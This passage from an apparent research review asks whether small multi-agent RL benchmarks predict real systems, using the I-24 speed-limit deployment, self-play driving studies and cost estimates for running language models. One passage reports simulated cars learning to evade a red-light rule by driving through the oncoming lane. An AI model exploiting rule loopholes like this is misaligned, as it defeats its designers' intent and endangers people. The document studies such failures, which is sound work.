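Still, the simulation shows that learning from rewards can shape a population of language-model agents even when no agent learns that way. The users learned from rewards, and the population drifted towards selfishness, as independent learners often do. If users keep switching to whatever earns more, small RL agents may therefore be a better guide to the market as a whole than to any one agent in it.

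### A case from live systems

Willis and colleagues cite a real-world case of AI systems damaging a shared resource. Crawlers competing to download training data for language models sent so much traffic to small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down. Each operator had a reason to download more, but together they cut off access for everyone, including themselves.

Small environments had shown this pattern before. In Melting Pot's Commons Harvest, every agent has a reason to take apples that the group would do better to leave. This is only a modest success for small environments, because it supports the claim that overuse can occur, which economists had already made about fisheries in the 1950s. A prediction based on the game would also have overstated the lasting damage, because a bare patch never regrows, whereas a website can recover when the traffic stops.

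The incident is an even weaker test of whether small networks predict the behaviour of language models, because a crawler that collects text for a language model doesn't have to contain one or learn from reward.

The incident also can't show whether live agents settle on partners too early or change their behaviour when someone rewords a task. To find out, researchers would need records of which models the agents run on, what their prompts contain and what each agent saw before it acted.

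### Established theory and new tests

La Malfa and colleagues argue that research on groups of language models neglects decades of work on multi-agent systems. Developers usually train each model alone to respond to users, then use prompts to script how it interacts with other agents. Most of these systems also run agents in a fixed sequence or in parallel, whereas independent agents would act at their own pace and have to handle messages that arrive at inconvenient times. Among more than 1,400 papers, La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 that explicitly modelled or discussed this asynchrony. They also examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour and found that only a few defined clear measures of it.

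They recommend training models on cooperation and competition from pretraining onwards, using structured languages for routine messages, and defining emergence in a way that experiments could refute. They also set out three objections to their position: a central orchestrator may be enough for most products, better memory may fix some of the problems with text environments, and biologists and economists also often study emergent behaviour by observing it.

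Akata and colleagues propose a "behavioural game theory for machines", which would study language models the way behavioural economists study people, by watching how they play well-understood games. Willis and colleagues argue for testing groups of agents as well, because a model can do well on individual benchmarks and still produce strategies that destroy cooperation when many agents use them. Flint and colleagues found group biases that tests of a single agent would miss.

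These positions can be reconciled. Established theory supplies the games and the standard of good play needed to show that GPT-4 lost 35 points by refusing to take turns. But researchers had to test the models to learn that GPT-4 would foresee its partner's move and ignore it, or that most models would look after a house better than a lake.

If developers followed La Malfa and colleagues' advice and trained models to cooperate and compete from the start, the models would acquire some of their behaviour in the way small RL agents do. Results from those agents might then apply more directly to these models.

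## Settings where reinforcement-learning agents remain in use

If the larger system also consists of RL agents, most of the differences between small networks and language models don't matter, and a benchmark only has to predict how agents of the same kind behave outside the simulator. The Cooperative AI Foundation's third condition covers this case. Meeting it requires evidence that an important setting uses RL agents now and that something else is unlikely to replace them. A simulated warehouse or power grid provides neither, since the operators of real ones may have no plans to use the trained agents.

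### Speed limits on a Tennessee highway

RL agents have set the speed limits on part of Interstate 24 near Nashville since 8 March 2024. They control 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of road, mainly to warn drivers about slow traffic ahead. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this system as the first field deployment of its kind.

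Each speed-limit sign is an agent. Every 30 seconds it receives five numbers: the speed and density of traffic at its own sensor, the speed and density at the next sign upstream, and the limit the next sign downstream has just chosen. It then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. The reward penalises high limits in congestion, encourages limits that step down gradually before a queue, and favours high limits when the road is clear.

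The team trained eight agents with MAPPO in TransModeler, a traffic simulator that models individual vehicles. The training road was seven miles long with one busy on-ramp. Each run covered two hours, with heavy traffic in the first hour and half as much in the second. The team then tested the trained policy on a simulated 17-mile road with 34 signs before using it on the real one. All the agents share one network, and each sees only its own neighbourhood however many signs there are, conditions that favour adding agents.

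Ordinary code restricts the network's choices by removing any that would make the speed limit drop by more than 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next. Further checks keep very high and very low limits close to the actual traffic speed, enforce local maximums, and lower the limit on any sign that shows a higher one than both its neighbours.

In its first six months the system made 34 million decisions. Signs without a special local maximum displayed the policy's choice unchanged about 98% of the time. At peak hours this fell to 93.0% for traffic towards Nashville and 86.5% in the other direction, so the checks changed more of the policy's choices at the times when the limits mattered most. These figures also exclude the choices that the code had removed beforehand.

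### From the simulator to the road

Zhang and colleagues checked the warnings against recordings from 15 weekday mornings by calculating what a driver would have met after passing each sign. When traffic ahead was slower than 30 miles per hour, the RL agents had posted the lowest limit 88.6% of the time. The rule-based algorithm that previously ran the signs would have done so 74.4% of the time. False warnings were equally rare with both. The older algorithm ran only in the background, so the recorded traffic had responded to the RL agents' limits, which may have slightly affected the comparison.

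The sensors mattered nearly as much as the algorithm. The agents used roadside radar readings averaged over 90 seconds. When the team gave the same policy finer data from cameras, correct warnings rose to 94.0% and missed warnings fell by almost half. The original policy scored 98.0% when judged against the radar data instead of the camera data, so an operator who tested the agents only with the sensors they ran on would have greatly overestimated their performance.

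A benchmark for this setting should therefore include late and averaged readings, and should score agents on what actually happened on the road. The US Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) describes a similar lesson from the state project team's experience, that developers should ideally wait for reliable field data before building a model.

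The share of drivers who obey the signs was also a guess, set at 5% in training. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, found that compliance on the real road was nearly perfect in the slow lane and much lower and more erratic in the fast lane, a difference that a single rate can't represent. Their measure counts any traffic moving at or near the limit as compliant, even if congestion forces it to, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 5%.

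### What happened to crashes

The crash figures, often quoted in the system's favour, show much less about the RL agents than they seem to. They come from comparing the year before the signs went live on 20 June 2023 with the year after. For the earlier year, Zhang and colleagues ran the algorithm on old sensor data to work out when it would have lowered the limits.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
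|---|---|---|
| While limits were lowered | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| While limits were normal | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a 26% lower crash rate, seems to come from adding the 14% fall in the first row to the 12% rise in the second. The total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. Secondary crashes, which happen in the disruption after an earlier crash, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 per month.

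The RL agents also controlled the signs for only a little over a quarter of the second year. Before that, the rule-based algorithm controlled them, and crashes had already fallen while it was in use. The State of Tennessee (2023) counted 204 crashes in the first two months, compared with 272 in the same months of 2022.

Later evaluations differ on the project's value. The state estimated that the decision system returned $4.98 for every dollar spent, partly by reducing delays, according to the US Department of Transportation's summary, *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026). Gu and Han put the return on the wider corridor project at $1.13 per dollar. They counted no savings from shorter delays because they found that delays had grown. The typical peak-hour delay towards Nashville rose from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes per mile,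 though more people were also driving that way. They estimated that the signs reduced rear-end crashes by 14.0%, using three stretches of two other Nashville highways for comparison.

On the road, rear-end crashes fell and delays rose. Simulations had also shown better safety and longer delays. In one scenario reported by the US Department of Transportation (2024), the method improved a safety measure by 30.8% and increased delay by 6.5%. This agreement does not clearly count as a successful prediction, because neither evaluation separates the effect of the RL agents from that of the signs themselves. Running the two algorithms in alternate weeks would have done so. So far, the road data show that agents trained in a small simulation can work on a real highway and give better warnings than a set of rules, but not how many crashes the agents prevent.

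### Cars that practise on copies of themselves

Driving is a better setting for studying conflict because each car has its own destination and some must give way. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that learned to drive across 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any human examples. The system, called Gigaflow, did well on three driving benchmarks, which included recorded traffic from real roads.

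Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), a team at the University of Tartu, want to put a driving policy trained by self-play into a real car. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they trained agents on a detailed map of their city, placing 32 of them in a square 200 metres across in each episode. The agents are rewarded for reaching waypoints and penalised for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. The size of most of these rewards and penalties varies between agents, so some drive carefully and others recklessly.

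The two Tartu models transferred poorly even to another simulator. On the main test routes in CARLA, which models vehicles in more detail, they scored 30 and 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. They made no meaningful progress there until the team added hidden variation to the training, making each car steer and accelerate up to 10% more or less than the policy's commands specified. This technique, called domain randomisation, stops a policy from relying on the exact physics of one simulator.

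Other failures came from the rules of the training environment and were not visible in the training scores. The environment represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and some cars learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane. This caused about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues examined. Most of the rest happened because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

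Newer systems transfer better. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained driving agents on real street maps with randomly generated traffic, roadworks and jaywalkers. One policy ranked first on both a standard planning benchmark and a harder one built around rare situations. It also learned to drive on the left where the map called for it. Self-play alone couldn't have determined which side to use, but the maps specified lane directions and the simulator penalised driving against them.

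These are still simulated results, and some of the tests are less interactive than they sound. In one test in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), the other vehicles replay recorded journeys, so they can't brake or give way if the tested car does something new. Some collisions are therefore hard to attribute to the policy, and the test can't show whether the policy cooperates.

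Driving may not need multi-agent training. *DriveZero* (2026) compared policies trained among recorded and rule-based traffic with policies trained among up to ten copies of themselves. Self-play had no consistent advantage, even though the self-play policies trained for twice as many updates. If single-agent RL is enough, driving may remain an RL setting, but MARL benchmarks may be of little use for understanding how its policies learn.

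### Smart signals that don't learn

Traffic signals are a popular subject for MARL research because every junction affects its neighbours, but cities may prefer simpler systems. In January 2026 Nashville announced new signals at 36 junctions. According to The Tennessee Tribune's *Metro Nashville unveils new smart signals operating on Lebanon Pike* (2026), these signals choose from a set of timings based on traffic conditions. A later phase is meant to make them fully adaptive, which needn't involve reinforcement learning either. A city's purchase of "smart" signals is therefore not enough for a signal-control benchmark to meet the third condition.

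### Could a language model do the job?

Large models may be too slow or too expensive for some jobs. The highway and the self-driving car give very different answers.

The highway agents have 30 seconds for each decision, which is plenty of time for a language model to write a short answer. But the limit at each sign depends on the limit chosen for the next sign downstream. A model that set the 34 signs towards Nashville one after another, at one second each, would take 34 seconds. It could avoid this by choosing all 34 limits in one answer.

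The 67 signs make 192,960 decisions a day, or about 70 million a year. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* gives a matching count for the system's first year. Model prices vary widely, so the estimates here use illustrative prices of $1 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The first two rows are based on the model reading 500 tokens per decision. The third is based on 5,000, because each call covers one whole direction of the highway.

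| How the model runs the signs | Cost per call | Calls per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign per call, with almost no writing | $0.0005 | 70.4 million | $35,000 |
| One sign per call, with 2,000 tokens of reasoning | $0.0205 | 70.4 million | $1.4 million |
| One direction per call, with 2,000 tokens of reasoning | $0.025 | 2.1 million | $53,000 |

Gu and Han assume that the corridor costs $1 million a year to operate and manage, so cost alone doesn't rule out using a language model to run the signs. But because the small network costs almost nothing to run, the language model would have to perform better to justify spending even $35,000.

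A car in the Tartu simulator makes a decision every tenth of a second, or 36,000 an hour. Using a language model at $0.0005 per decision would cost $18 an hour per car. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning per decision, it would cost $738 an hour, and the reasoning couldn't finish in a tenth of a second. The smaller of the two Tartu training runs covered 57 years of driving, or about 18 billion decisions. Making them with a language model would cost $9 million even at the cheapest rate, whereas the Tartu team used one GPU for eight to ten days.

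Fast control and long training therefore favour small networks, but these reasons don't apply to a system that acts only twice a minute. Cheaper large models would further weaken the cost argument for small networks, but they still couldn't act within a tenth of a second unless they also became much faster.

### Human data, privacy and guarantees

The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts a shortage of human data as a reason to train agents from scratch. The highway system faced this shortage because human operators don't set 67 speed limits by hand every 30 seconds. The shortage may not last, though, because the RL agents have now made tens of millions of decisions that another model could learn from. Zhang and colleagues have published the deployed algorithm and a sample of its inputs and outputs.

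Human driving data is abundant, but most of it is uneventful. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives an example of a car that starts close to the edge of the road. A model trained to imitate people drifted off the road, while the same kind of model trained by self-play slowed down and steered back. Human drivers rarely get into that position, so their data contains few examples of how to recover from it.

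A little human data can still help when other training data is scarce. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on only ten maps had a driving score of 0.312. Adding 30 minutes of human driving raised this to 0.425, while adding three hours raised it only to 0.361. More varied simulation raised the score far more, to 0.868 for policies trained on 1,000 maps with no human data.

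The score may not measure how human-like the driving is, though, and that is where human data is most useful. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. Copies of a policy that train together can learn to pass each other safely in ways that no human driver would expect. *SPACeR* addresses this by rewarding the policy for staying close to a large model of human driving.

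Privacy is a weak reason to keep the highway agents instead of using an outside model. Their sensors report average speeds for each lane, which an operator could send to such a model without identifying anyone. Privacy would matter more in settings where the agents act on customer or household records.

The hard limits on the highway come from the code around the network, and the same code could check a language model's choices, so guarantees are not a reason to prefer the small network. But people can test the small network almost completely. If an engineer divides each of the four sensor readings into 20 levels and combines them with the five possible limits on the next sign, there are 20⁴ × 5, or 800,000, cases to run. The policy could still do something odd between two levels. But no comparable test exists for a language model that reads free text, and a highway authority has good reason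 to care about this.

The rules that the RL agents replaced are a more realistic alternative to them than a language model. They are even cheaper, and easier to explain to motorists. Variable limits also seem to help elsewhere. The US Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports that a system in Virginia reduced the rate of fatal and injury crashes by 22%. If most of the benefit comes from having variable limits at all, an operator might decide that a learned policy isn't worth maintaining. However, a new version of the Tennessee system spends about a month in testing before the state begins its own acceptance checks, so nobody will replace the agents without a good reason.

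### One network for several games

The best evidence that pretrained models could displace specialised RL agents is *MARL-GPT* (Nesterova, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), a single transformer with only seven million parameters trained to play SMACv2, a football game and a pathfinding game in which robots cross a grid without colliding. It learned offline from about 1.5 billion recorded examples of expert play, partly by imitation and partly from the rewards in the recordings. An earlier transformer for such games, described in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022), learned by trial and error.

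In five of six SMACv2 battles, the model did at least as well as the specialised RL agents whose play it had learned from. In full football matches, it nearly equalled them against easy and medium opponents, but it won only 68% of matches against hard ones, compared with their 94%. It coped much less well with changes in the number of agents. One version trained on teams of five won none of its ten-against-ten battles between two Terran armies, though a short period of further training on larger teams raised its win rate to 88%.

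MARL-GPT replaces RL agents in play but still depends on them for its data. The experts that supplied its StarCraft and football data were RL agents, and each of the three experts for full football matches needed 20 billion training steps. A MARL benchmark could therefore remain useful to whoever trains the experts, even if the final product contains no RL agent.

For pathfinding, the expert was a conventional planner that uses information about every robot to search for collision-free routes. On warehouse maps that were not used to train MARL-GPT, the planner completed 2.35 deliveries per time step and MARL-GPT completed 1.02. A version trained only by imitation completed 1.47, so the reward-based part of the training had made it worse. If a warehouse already tracks all its robots, its operators have little reason to discard that information and have each robot act only on what it can see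 nearby. Learned policies might become attractive when there are so many robots that the planner's search takes too long, but these simulations didn't test that.

### Controllers with a larger model around them

Pretrained models and RL agents can also be combined. In *TerraTransfer* (2026), a self-play policy that receives a list of nearby objects is the teacher for a model that drives from camera images. The car would run the camera-based model, and reinforcement learning would be used only in the simulator. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reverses the order, using self-play on a new city's map to adapt a policy already trained in another city. In one example, a policy trained in Singapore caused two collisions in Boston before it was adapted and none afterward.

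A language model could also set goals for an RL controller. The Tartu policies would suit this well because they take the size of their penalties as an input, so a program could make a car more cautious by changing a few numbers, without retraining. On the highway, staff can already lower the maximum limit for roadworks. A language model that read incident reports and suggested a new maximum every ten minutes would make 144 calls a day, costing under $4 at the prices above.

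An arrangement like this would make the RL agents harder to replace, because they would do the work that the slow model is not good at. But benchmarks would need to test the agents under the whole range of goals they might receive, since a policy that cooperates under one fixed reward may behave differently when another model keeps giving it new goals. That model may also change with every new release.

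Robotics also seems to be moving towards larger models. Nesterova and colleagues note that researchers commonly use pretrained models for robots that take their goals as text, although such models are less common where several agents act together. An applicant who expects fleets of robots to keep running small RL policies should explain why pretrained models will remain less common there.

### Which settings qualify

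| Setting | Use of several RL agents | Third condition |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits on Interstate 24 | in use since March 2024 | met for now, but replacement is affordable |
| Self-driving cars | simulated, with a real trial planned in Tartu | plausible for training, unproven on the road |
| Nashville's new traffic signals | none announced | not met |
| Warehouse routing | simulated, with a central planner ahead | not met |

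The highway is the strongest example of reinforcement-learning agents still in use, but it would be an awkward choice for an applicant to the Cooperative AI Foundation. All 67 signs have one owner, run the same network and serve the same purpose. The foundation doesn't expect to fund work that assumes control over how every agent is designed or trained, and the highway system depends on that control.

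Cars from competing companies would be a much better fit, because no company controls the others' training. A useful benchmark would put driving policies from separate teams on the same narrow street, as Melting Pot puts agents with unfamiliar partners. Pricing software also has separate owners with conflicting aims, but there is little evidence that many sellers use Q-learners.

Applicants who work on advertising auctions, electricity networks or robot fleets could make a similar case. They would need to name an operator that already runs several RL agents, say how often those agents act, and explain why a set of rules or a larger model would not work as well.
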